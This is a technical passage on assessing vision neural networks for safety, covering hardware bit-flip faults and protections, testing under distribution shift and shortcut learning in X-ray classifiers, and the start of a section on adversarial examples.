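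The zeros came mostly from defects in control logic that prevented a computation. Such a defect often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks. Zeroing the results of a single warp changed YOLOv3's output in only 4% of FP32 runs, but larger zeroed regions may do more harm. In the toy network, replacing the pooled value of 24 with zero changes the output from "pedestrian" to "empty road".

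These percentages may not apply in other settings. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects, not particle strikes, and ran 63 small arithmetic programs instead of a neural network. The chip was a data-centre model reduced to two processor blocks. The test setup may also explain some of the zeros, because the output memory started out filled with zeros and a skipped computation left them there. In a camera system that reuses its memory, the same defect could leave values from an earlier frame, and the network might then keep reporting an empty road after a pedestrian has stepped into it.

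### What single-bit injection is still good for

A single bit flip remains a fair model of most particle strikes on weights stored in memory without ECC. Simulating flips also takes little compute and is repeatable, so an engineer can inject the same 10,000 flips before and after a design change and see within hours whether the change helped.

Comparisons based on single-bit flips can mislead when they cross number formats. Single-bit flips changed YOLOv3's output in 9.3% of FP16 runs and 2.9% of FP32 runs, a threefold difference, but with all four fault types together the figures were 27.6% and 25.7%. Single-bit flips are safer for comparing versions of one network in one format on one chip. The best versions can then be tested with faults that corrupt many values, and a beam test can measure the error rate.

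Chipmakers such as NVIDIA also run these tests. NVIDIA measures FIT rates at ChipIR to decide how much ECC a design needs. It lists complicated setups as one drawback of putting a complete PC in the beam. The neutrons can also disable parts other than the GPU. An assessor may therefore find it easier to get measurements for a memory circuit than for the car's whole computer.

### Error-correcting memory

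ECC suits weights well because a flipped bit in a stored weight persists. It misses errors in arithmetic and control logic, and it has trouble with faults that hit many neighbouring bits. *RangeGuard* (2026) examines a type of memory fault that can corrupt up to 32 consecutive bits, typically after a failure in the circuit that drives part of a memory row. The ordinary ECC in its comparison corrected 0.003% of these cases. *RangeGuard* proposes approximate correction, which limits how far a damaged value can be from the original instead of restoring it exactly.

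Chipkill, a strong form of ECC, can survive the loss of an entire memory chip. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that applying it to all data increased memory energy use by 40% and reduced performance by 20% on programs that mainly compute.

### Clipping activations

Before deployment, engineers can record the normal range of activations in each layer. The deployed network keeps activations within that range. If the pooled value in the toy network normally lies between 0 and 40, a corrupted value of 10³⁷ becomes 40. The result is still wrong, but it can no longer overwhelm the other values. *Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods, FT-ClipAct and Ranger, which need no hardware changes.

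Clipping doesn't catch errors inside the normal range. It would miss the flip that turns 24 into 8 and every value corrupted to zero, which was the most common corruption in the GPU simulation. INT8 networks also gain less from clipping because their format already limits the damage.

*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) adds that clipping mainly suits classifiers. A network that predicts a quantity needs its activations to be the right size, and clipping can distort them. This could affect the pedestrian detector, which predicts the position and size of each box, so its designer should check the boxes separately from the class scores.

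### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum tests a matrix multiplication by computing the sum of its results in a second way. In the toy network, multiplying four rows of pixels by the filter gives 24, −1, 22 and −3, which add up to 42. Adding the four rows first and multiplying the combined row by the filter also gives 42.

Suppose the 22 loses its leading bit and becomes 6. The results now add up to 26, so the check shows an error of −16. A second checksum, which multiplies each result by its position before adding, can locate the wrong result. This checksum should be 1 × 24 − 2 × 1 + 3 × 22 − 4 × 3 = 76, but it is 28, an error of −48. Dividing −48 by −16 gives 3, so the third result is wrong, and adding 16 corrects it. *V-ABFT* (2026) gives the general form of this scheme.

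A corrupted weight can go undetected because both calculations use it. With the sign flip from the earlier filter example, the results 6, −7, 4 and −5 add up to −2, and the combined row also gives −2. To catch this error, the device has to keep a checksum of the weights computed before the fault.

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adding checksums to a CNN's matrix multiplications slowed the network by more than 50%, because the matrices are small and irregular. Their method applies checksums to whole convolutions instead, and works regardless of how the chip computes them. It added 4% to 8% to the running time of four networks.

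In floating point, rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the check needs a tolerance. The usual formula for the tolerance fails in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) instead measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications of large random matrices. He set the tolerance so that about one healthy multiplication in a million would raise an alarm, then flipped bits in the results. The check caught 76% of single exponent flips, short of the 90% target he had set in advance, and none of 600 samples with flips in the lowest mantissa bits.

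Those low-bit flips changed a value by about 3% at most, so missing them should rarely matter to a classifier. The missed exponent flips are more worrying. Khosla also cites a 2025 study by Jeffrey Ma and colleagues, in which a checksum failed to flag the corruption on 14 of 15 data-centre machines known to compute wrongly.

At a rate of one false alarm per million convolutions, a network with 50 convolutions running at 30 frames a second would raise a false alarm about every 11 minutes, because it does 1,500 convolutions a second. Khosla also found that some exponent flips make the checksum infinite or "not a number", and that a plain comparison with the tolerance treated the result as normal. In one group of tests, this made the check miss errors in up to 14% of the samples, all of them glaring.

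### Running the computation two or three times

Comparing two copies of a computation can reveal an error, and a majority vote among three can correct it. The copies need separate or well-protected weights, because a corrupted weight they share will produce the same wrong answer in each.

Tedeschi and colleagues designed an accelerator for satellites that can switch duplication on and off. In its safe mode, two halves of the arithmetic array do the same computation at slightly different times, so a single disturbance is less likely to affect both in the same way. If their results differ, the hardware recovers by itself. The accelerator has three copies of its small controller, and error-correcting codes (ECC) protect the connection to memory. The safe mode reduced faulty executions by 96% in gate-level fault injection.

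The chip is 15% larger than the unprotected version, and its safe mode processes 48% less data per second. A pedestrian detector that needed the chip's full speed to process 30 frames a second would process only about 16 in safe mode. In the fast mode, where the two halves of the chip do different work, speed falls by only 5%. A satellite can use the fast mode to sort photographs and the safe mode to avoid collisions, but a car's pedestrian detector needs the safe mode whenever it is running.

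Rech argues that full duplication suits cars badly because of its cost and the short time available per frame, and because most faults wouldn't have changed the detection anyway. Designers have therefore looked for ways to repeat only part of the work:

- *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) recomputes only the neurons with the largest values. In a small network similar to LeNet-5, checking about 5% of all multiplications was enough to catch every misclassification observed. The experiment concerned the fully connected layers, so it says little about faults in the convolutions.
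- *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) proposes a detector for an AI accelerator that caught more than 98% of errors. At low fault rates it protected networks about as well as full duplication, which remained the best option when faults were frequent.
- Selective triplication copies only the layers that an injection campaign has shown to be critical. Memory is the expensive part. When Nijsink and colleagues triplicated the memories of their chip, the logic grew by about 5% but the memory went from 36 to 108 KB.

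Another approach is to limit the number of registers a CNN can use, which leaves fewer places where a particle can do damage. Gava (2023) tested this with neutrons on two small Arm processors. Critical faults became less frequent, but the network took 32% longer to run.

### Training with faults

In fault-aware training, engineers corrupt values while the network is learning so that it relies less on any single value. The finished network needs no extra hardware. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) lists the resources needed for training and a possible loss of accuracy on fault-free hardware as drawbacks. A manufacturer that has already validated its network would also have to repeat all its pedestrian-recognition tests.

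Ma and Bloom combined fault-aware training with a program that spots implausible weights and rebuilds them from the rest of the row. When they allowed prediction error to grow by 5%, the median time a device could run before reloading clean weights became 2.04 times as long, compared with 1.62 times for ordinary ECC. They assumed that a third of particle strikes flip several neighbouring bits, which puts ECC at a large disadvantage. The networks were small, fully connected and designed to predict quantities, so a CNN would need its own test.

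### Watching the network for symptoms

A fault detector is a program that checks for signs of a fault while the network runs. In *DOC*, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) built one for an FP32 version of ResNet-20 and tested it with 4,160 faults in the weights. The detector adds up the outputs of each convolutional layer and raises an alarm if a sum is far above normal. If the sums are normal but the two highest class scores are close together, which happened for about 5.5% of images, it runs a few test images with known answers.

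| Test images | Wrong answers caught | Dangerous faults caught | Average extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.53% | 17.22% | very little |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% | about 6% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% | about 28% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% | about 116% |

The top row shows how coverage figures can mislead. Checking the sums caught 98.53% of the wrong answers but only 17.22% of the faults that could cause one. Flips in the top exponent bit cause most of the wrong answers because each one affects so many images, and they are easy to detect. The other faults each cause errors on only a few images, but in a car those could be the ones with a half-hidden pedestrian. An INT8 network's weights have no exponent bits, so the 98.53% figure probably wouldn't apply to it.

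Testing with 21 images takes more computation on average than running the network twice. But a second run with the same damaged weight would usually repeat the error, whereas a test image can expose it. The tests also run in bursts. If one image takes 20 milliseconds, 21 take 0.42 seconds, most of the half second that the example requirement allows.

Cano-Páez and colleagues use a small second network to detect unusual patterns in the class scores. For instance, when a damaged network reads a handwritten 5 as a 7, the other scores may still follow the pattern typical of a 5. Across five CNNs, the second network caught 91% to 95% of the misclassifications caused by single bit flips in the parameters. It increased the number of parameters by about 1% or less and required no change to the CNN.

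The detector's false-alarm rate was between 3% and 12%. At 30 frames a second, even 3% means almost one false alarm a second, while a real fault may occur once in several years, so nearly every alarm would be false. The response therefore has to be something the car can do all the time, which rules out an emergency stop. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and analysing the image again, which is reasonable for the versions with lower false-alarm rates.

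### Injecting faults again

After adding a protection, the assessor has to repeat the fault-injection campaign on the complete system. The assessor can't just multiply the old failure rate by the share of faults that the protection missed in a published test, because that share depends on the mix of faults.

Suppose critical faults occur at 50 FIT and a detector catches 98.5% of those that produce huge values but only 40% of the others. If all the faults produce huge values, 0.75 FIT goes undetected, but if only half do, the figure rises to about 15 FIT, which is over the ASIL D limit. The new campaign should therefore include faults that the designers didn't have in mind, such as zeroed blocks for a network with clipping or flipped weights for one with checksums.

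The protection can also fail. Clipping limits and checksums are stored in memory, where bits can flip, and a clipping limit that drops to zero would make a whole layer output only zeros for every image. For selective triplication, Cano-Páez and colleagues call for a second campaign to validate the protected design.

Changes made for reasons other than safety can be just as important. *Radiation-Induced Soft Error Assessment of a Multithreaded MobileNet CNN Model* describes neutron tests of one CNN on a multicore processor. Splitting the work among four threads made the network 2.67 times as fast, but multithreading could increase critical faults up to fivefold. A software engineer might make that change to save time and energy without considering its effect on safety.

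The repeated campaign should record whether each protection catches the fault and how long it takes to respond. For the example car, an alarm, a reload of the weights and a correct detection all have to fit within half a second.

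## Testing on images unlike the training data

Protecting the chip does not reduce the errors a network learns in training. Developers usually estimate how common these errors are by setting aside a random part of their images, training the network on the rest and reporting its accuracy on the images they set aside. This accuracy is a fair estimate for new images from the same source, but it is usually too high for images from other sources.

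Suppose every image for the example pedestrian detector comes from one camera model, in one town, in summer. The held-out images share the camera, streets and summer clothes with the training images, so the test does not penalize a network that depends on any of these. Splitting video frames at random is even worse, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture, and one can land in the training set and the other in the test set. The team should split by drive instead, as medical researchers split by patient. Separate collections can overlap too. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) tests networks on a different set of pet photographs from the one used in training, but only after the removal of 501 identical files.

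*Elbow trauma in children* describes two models that look for injuries in X-rays. On internal test images, their AUROCs were 0.983 and 0.975. (AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random abnormal image a higher score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On images from 120 outside patients, the AUROCs were 0.916 and 0.793. The weaker model raised a false alarm for 32 of the 61 children with normal X-rays, compared with 12 for the other. The internal AUROCs, which were only 0.008 apart, gave little indication of this difference.

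### Adding damage in graded steps

The easiest test is to corrupt ordinary test images. Many researchers use a set of 15 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, each at five levels of severity. The set includes several kinds of noise and blur, artificial snow, frost and fog, changes in brightness and contrast, and compression artefacts. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with these corruptions applied.

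A common summary is the relative accuracy drop, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) defines as

relative accuracy drop = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / clean accuracy

*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) gives accuracies for clean images and for artificial snow, from which the drop follows:

| Network | Clean | Snow | Relative drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
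| ResNet-50 (CNN) | 80.1% | 44.3% | 45% |
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | 85.5% | 65.4% | 24% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 76.8% | 45.7% | 40% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 84.6% | 69.0% | 18% |

The relative drop in accuracy can make a poor network look better than a good one. A network that falls from 50% to 45% in snow has a relative drop of 10%, and one that falls from 90% to 75% has a drop of 17%, but the second is still far more accurate in snow. The relative drop can also hide a large increase in errors when accuracy starts high. A fall from 97% to 90% is a drop of only 7%, yet the error rate more than triples. An assessor should therefore compare accuracy on the corrupted images with the requirement, and use the relative drop only to see how sensitive the network is to corruption.

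Averaging accuracy over severities hides the point at which a network stops working. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add 14 changes, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, at adjustable strength. It recorded each image's failure point, the lowest strength at which the classifier gets the image wrong. In one weather test, a ResNet-50 stayed at about 95% accuracy up to a strength of 1.5 and began to lose accuracy at 2.0, most of all in fog. The ranking of models can also change with strength. In the painting style, a vision transformer did better than the other models at low strength but worse at high strength.

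For the pedestrian detector, the assessor would raise the severity of each corruption until the misses exceed the limit, then check whether the stated operating conditions include weather that bad. The corruption should also be realistic over time, because the requirement counts misses of half a second or longer. A smear on the lens stays in the same place for the whole clip. If the test uses a new smear for every frame, the detector may recover in the next frame, and the test will understate the danger.

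### Whether artificial weather can replace real weather

Researchers disagree about how far these tests can stand in for real photographs. The strongest case in favour comes from Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took many segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images, and tested each one twice: on Cityscapes images with the 15 corruptions at medium severity, and on ACDC, which has photographs of similar streets in real fog, rain and snow and at night. They then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agree across networks, where a correlation of 1 is perfect agreement:

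| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 15 | Average of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

They conclude from the top row that "we do not need to go into the wild" for such images. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which presents the same analysis, argues for using artificial corruptions rather than making the effort to capture real ones.

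The lower rows don't support that for every condition. The squared correlation for fog is 0.12, so results on artificial fog account for only about 12% of the variation between networks in real fog. Surprisingly, artificial frost predicts results in real fog better than artificial fog does. The poor result for night is less surprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

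Dünkel and colleagues take the opposite view and write that simple corruptions often fail to capture real changes. But their generated weather has a similar problem. The ResNet-50 scored higher on it than on real photographs of bad weather from the OOD-CV benchmark. Dünkel and colleagues suspect that the real photographs are harder partly because they also differ in image quality and size.

Part of the dispute arises because the results are used both to compare networks and to judge whether a network is safe. A high correlation means that a network that is more accurate than others in artificial snow will probably be more accurate in real snow too, but it doesn't show how many pedestrians the network will miss. If every network lost twice as much accuracy in real snow as in artificial snow, the correlation could still be perfect. Artificial corruptions are therefore useful for comparing versions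 during development, but a safety requirement sets an absolute limit, and checking it requires real images of each condition in which the car may drive.

### New sites, cameras and seasons

Moving a network to a new hospital can make its decisions much worse while barely changing its AUROC. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a CNN and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested both on images from Stanford and Hanoi. At Stanford, the CNN's average AUROC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but its sensitivity for edema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, fell from 42.4% to 0.8% (one of the 121 X-rays that showed edema).

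AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a network scores sick patients at about 0.6 and healthy ones at about 0.3, and flags everything above 0.5. If all scores at a new hospital are 0.2 lower, the sick patients still rank first, at 0.4, so AUROC stays the same, but the network no longer flags any of them. The assessor should therefore test with the threshold that will be used in deployment. A hospital can reset the threshold using its own images, but it then needs other local images to test the new threshold.

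Scores can also improve at a new site. In Hanoi, the CNN's AUROC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels are a likely reason, since the Hanoi labels came from a consensus of five radiologists, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Before attributing a change in score to the network, an assessor should find out who labelled the images and how.

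A network's results can differ even between two sets of patients at one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set and 0.67 on another whose collection ended 11 months later. The collection periods overlapped, so the passage of time is only one possible explanation for the difference.

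Changing one condition at a time, where possible, helps show which change causes the errors. A team testing a pedestrian detector trained on summer images could film the same streets in winter with the same camera, then in summer with a new camera, before filming in another town. If they change everything at once and the detector misses twice as many pedestrians, the team won't know whether to buy a better camera or collect images of people in winter coats.

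### Splitting the results by group

A test set can include every relevant kind of image and still hide a failure in the average. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of the groups that the assessor has defined. In this example, the group makes up 5% of the cases:

| Images | Number | Wrong | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The group | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| All others | 9,500 | 150 | 98.4% |
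| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 97% |

Half of all errors fall on a group that makes up 5% of the images. If the team eliminated every error outside this group, overall accuracy would rise to 98.5%, but accuracy within the group would still be 70%. For the pedestrian detector, the group might be people under umbrellas, and the team would compare miss rates.

Evaluators can use the hazard analysis and the list of triggering conditions to decide which groups to define, such as children, wheelchair users, people in dark clothes and people half hidden by parked cars. In medicine, age, sex and scanner model are obvious ways to group patients, but whether a patient has already been treated can matter more. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a CNN that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with a chest drain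 and 0.770 on images without one. Chest drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so the CNN did worse on patients whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

Accuracy estimates for small groups of images are imprecise. If a test set of 1,000 images contains 50 from one group and the network gets 35 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that group runs from about 55% to 82%. When many groups are tested, the lowest score is also partly due to chance. If a network with a true accuracy of 97% on every group is tested on 20 groups of 50 images, there is almost a three in four chance that at least one group will score 92% or lower. The assessor should collect more images of a low-scoring group before concluding that the network has a problem with it. The assessor should also collect more before deciding, from only 50 images, that the network is reliable on a group where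 errors would be dangerous.

### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue, such as the chest drain, that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no dependable connection to it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana, and trained a CNN, DenseNet-121, to find signs of pneumonia.

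The CNNs performed significantly worse on images from outside hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The largest gap was for a CNN trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together, which had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 was itself misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

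The pooled figure is higher than both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Anything that reveals the hospital therefore helps to rank the pooled images. Sorting them by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861. A CNN trained to recognize the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right.

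Zech and colleagues then tested whether networks exploit this. They built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall, 5% of patients in each set had pneumonia, but the division between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
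| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on images from the hospitals it was trained on when the hospital was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, but it did no better on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

Training and using a network in a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another CNN correctly identified whether each of 6,254 images came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

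During the pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 images from one source and their healthy images from another, which created almost perfect conditions for networks to learn shortcuts. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). They combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

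They also ruled out some other explanations. The gap remained with simpler networks, and when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the Spanish images, where positives and negatives came from the same region, also did well on held-out images from that dataset and badly on the other dataset.

### How to expose a shortcut

A network that relies on a shortcut can still pass the obvious first check, a test on images from another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that CNNs could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too. If more men than women have the disease at both the training hospital and the new one, a network that partly bases its diagnosis on sex can pass the outside test.

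To test whether a detector relies on background cues, the assessor covers the object and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. If the detector still reports a pedestrian when the pedestrian is covered, it may be responding to something in the background, such as a zebra crossing. Because a blank patch is itself unfamiliar to the network, the assessor should also cover random patches of the same size for comparison.

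Masking everything except the object is less conclusive. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes work by Bassi and Attux, who cut out the lungs before classifying the image and still found signs of bias from the choice of database. Zech's group offers a possible reason. On average, 36 of the 49 regions into which their CNN divided an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. (Each region in the last layers of a CNN also draws on its surroundings, so this doesn't prove that the clue lies inside the lungs.)

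Swapping a suspected cue between images gives the most direct evidence of whether a network relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues exchanged the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. A team testing a pedestrian detector could run a similar test by adding a zebra crossing to an image of an empty road or removing one from under a pedestrian.

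Heatmaps that mark the most influential parts of an image can suggest which cues to swap, and DeGrave and colleagues want hospitals to use such methods before deployment. Chapagai's results limit what heatmaps can do after that. The CNN's heatmap had its peak in the right place for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked the same images. At the NIH, the share of the heatmap that fell on the chest was no better than chance at separating correct alarms from false ones. A plausible heatmap is therefore no reason to trust an individual diagnosis. (Whether the network's own confidence is any better is a separate question.)

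*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later paper, looks for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic network. It uses small detectors that each respond to one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can separate positive images from negative ones, its cue is a potential shortcut. The researchers found that both cues were potential shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the positive Spanish images in the DeGrave study, so a dataset can pass this check and still contain other shortcuts.

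A network also doesn't use every available cue. Hoffer, Fine and Soudry (2018), in *On the Blindspots of Convolutional Networks*, hid the correct answer in small photographs in six ways, for example in the value of a single pixel. Simpler models used it to score between 98.4% and 100%. A 56-layer CNN scored 84.9% every time, the same as without the hidden answer. A cue in the data is therefore a reason to run a swap test, because only that test can show whether the network depends on the cue.

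### Equal scores, different networks

Two networks with the same design, training images and test score can behave differently on unfamiliar images. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, and a number called the seed determines both. With one seed, a pedestrian detector might depend mainly on legs, and with another on heads and shoulders. Both detectors would do equally well on people in full view, but only the second would find someone whose legs are hidden behind a parked car.

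*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data. Developers often treat such networks as equivalent, and D'Amour and colleagues consider underspecification a key reason networks do unexpectedly badly in real use.

Robustness can vary far more between random seeds than ordinary accuracy. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites Picard's study of ResNet-50 networks from 50 seeds, in which the best and worst accuracies on ImageNet were only 0.5 percentage points apart. Its own experiments measured the share of images for which a proof guarantees that no sufficiently small change can alter the network's answer. The best and worst results were 83 percentage points apart, with only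 ten seeds.

An assessor should therefore ask for stress tests on several seeds. If the results vary widely, the developer can't assume that retraining will produce an equally good network, and needs to repeat the stress tests on the exact weights that will ship. Choosing the seed with the best ordinary test score doesn't solve this. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* also cites a study by Jordan in which the seeds that did best on one test set did no better than average on a second. Choosing the seed by its stress-test score makes more sense, but that score is then partly luck, so the developer needs to retest the chosen network on fresh images.

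Seeds also cast doubt on small differences between designs. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add the variation between seeds to the usual uncertainty from a limited test set:

total variance = variance from the test set + δ_A² + δ_B²

δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds for the two methods. If both are one percentage point, the difference between the methods has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 points, however large the test set is. A one-point lead then has about a 24% chance of favouring the worse method. In simulations, Sanchez and colleagues needed leads of more than three points to be confident which method was better. They took the one-point figure from medical studies with at most a few hundred test images, and expect less variation on larger sets.

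### CNNs and transformers under the same conditions

Early reports that vision transformers cope better than CNNs with unfamiliar images often compared large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller CNNs, according to the review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026). Dünkel and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with the same training data and similar numbers of weights. They measured how much each network's errors grew under their 14 changes, as a fraction of the growth for the old CNN AlexNet. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) gives average accuracies under six artificial corruptions for similar networks, though it may not have matched their training:

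| Network | Growth in errors, relative to AlexNet (lower is better) | Accuracy under corruption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet (CNN) | 0.790 | 54.0% |
| ConvNeXt (CNN) | 0.686 | 62.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.926 | 58.5% |
| DeiT3 (transformer) | 0.610 | 69.8% |

(The ResNet has 152 layers in the first column of figures and 50 in the second.)

DeiT3 comes first in both columns, ahead of the best CNN. But DeiT3 and ViT are transformers with nearly the same architecture, and they differ mainly in their training. The gap between them in the first column is 0.316, about four times the gap between DeiT3 and ConvNeXt, so training evidently matters more here than the choice between convolution and attention. VMamba, from a third family called state-space models, did slightly better than all four, at 0.574.

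On chest X-rays, the transformers' advantage disappears. Chapagai's CNN had a slightly higher AUROC than the transformer both at Stanford (0.824 against 0.803) and in Hanoi (0.893 against 0.886), but the differences are too small to show which is better. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites work by Rafferty and Rajan on four X-ray collections, in which no architecture was consistently robust and the datasets were the main cause of failure. Janizek, who co-wrote the COVID-19 study, similarly said in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that new architectures had a limited effect, while better data had a "very sizable impact". A manufacturer that replaces its CNN with a transformer still has to repeat every test in this section.

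### What helps

More varied data helps most clearly when it stops a cue from predicting the answer. In Zech's experiment, all five training sets came from the same two hospitals, but only the set with equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals produced a network that did as well on images from Indiana as on its own held-out images. DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. For pedestrian detection, this means collecting images of empty crossings and of people crossing where there are no stripes.

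Augmentation adds altered copies of the training images. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on their generated images and gained more than 10% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) also reports a benefit from synthetic images with altered styles. But synthetic images are a poor replacement for real ones. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, a ResNet-50 trained on synthetic images fell from 42.9% to 5.1% under one kind of noise, while the version trained on real images fell from 80.1% to 56.3%. An assessor should ask which corruptions the developer used in training, because good results on those corruptions are weak evidence of robustness to others.

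Pretraining on more images reduced the growth in errors of Dünkel's ViT from 0.926 to 0.722. Self-supervised pretraining, which needs no labels, reduced it to between 0.636 and 0.732 without additional images. DeiT3's training recipe did slightly better than any of these, at 0.610. These figures are all for transformers, so a CNN would need its own comparison.

Building a known symmetry into a network can make it more accurate on images unlike its training data. A tissue sample has no natural top or bottom, so a network that looks for cancer in it should give the same answer when the slide is turned. *Benefit of Structured Representations* describes a version of ConvNeXt with this rotational symmetry built in, which was 2.25 percentage points more accurate than the original on slides from hospitals outside the training data. It did better on nine of ten sets of slides, by up to 8.81 points.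 Pedestrians are nearly always upright, so the same change would probably help less in a network that detects them for a car.

Protection against one kind of change often does not carry over to another. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) tested networks on realistic edits to the content of images. Accuracy fell, and neither networks trained to resist inputs chosen to cause errors nor networks built to withstand distribution shift solved the problem. The drop came from the edits, since accuracy on unedited synthetic images stayed the same or improved.

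## Testing worst-case inputs and proving bounds

Tests on images taken in snow, with new cameras or at other hospitals estimate a network's average error rate. Snow changes an image in ways that don't depend on the network, but a person who wants a car to miss a stop sign can search for the change that works best. A worst-case test likewise searches, within stated limits, for any input that makes the network fail.

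Worst-case tests belong in a safety assessment when someone may interfere with what the camera sees. The ISO 21448 calculation for triggering conditions helps little here. An attacker repeats whatever works, so the probability of failure can be close to 1, and the frequency of attacks depends on people's intentions, which traffic surveys can't measure. Worst-case tests are also appropriate when a change is so small that it must never alter the decision. For example, saving an X-ray in another file format may shift each pixel by one or two intensity levels, and the diagnosis should stay the same.

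### Searching for the worst small change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a size limit ε, to change the network's answer. The most common limit applies to each pixel separately. With an ε of 8/255, each pixel can become up to 8 levels brighter or darker on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice.

The toy network outputs "pedestrian" as long as its pooled value, normally 24, stays above 9. Making the first column of the patch one unit brighter and the third column one unit darker lowers both of the large filter outputs, 24 and 22, by 6. Changing each pixel in those columns by just over 2.5 units, on the patch's scale from 0 to 9, therefore turns "pedestrian" into "empty road". Random noise rarely does this. If every pixel moves up or down by 3 units at random, the output changes only if all eight pixels in those two columns move in the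 harmful direction, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening.

In a real network, a search program finds the harmful direction from the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each pixel. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. The program moves the pixels a little, recalculates the gradient and repeats, staying within ε.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly even after such a search. This figure is optimistic because a better search might find errors that this one missed. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this kind of test, lists a network that scored 75.28% under the standard set of attacks and 73.10% under a stronger one.

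### Robust accuracy and its price

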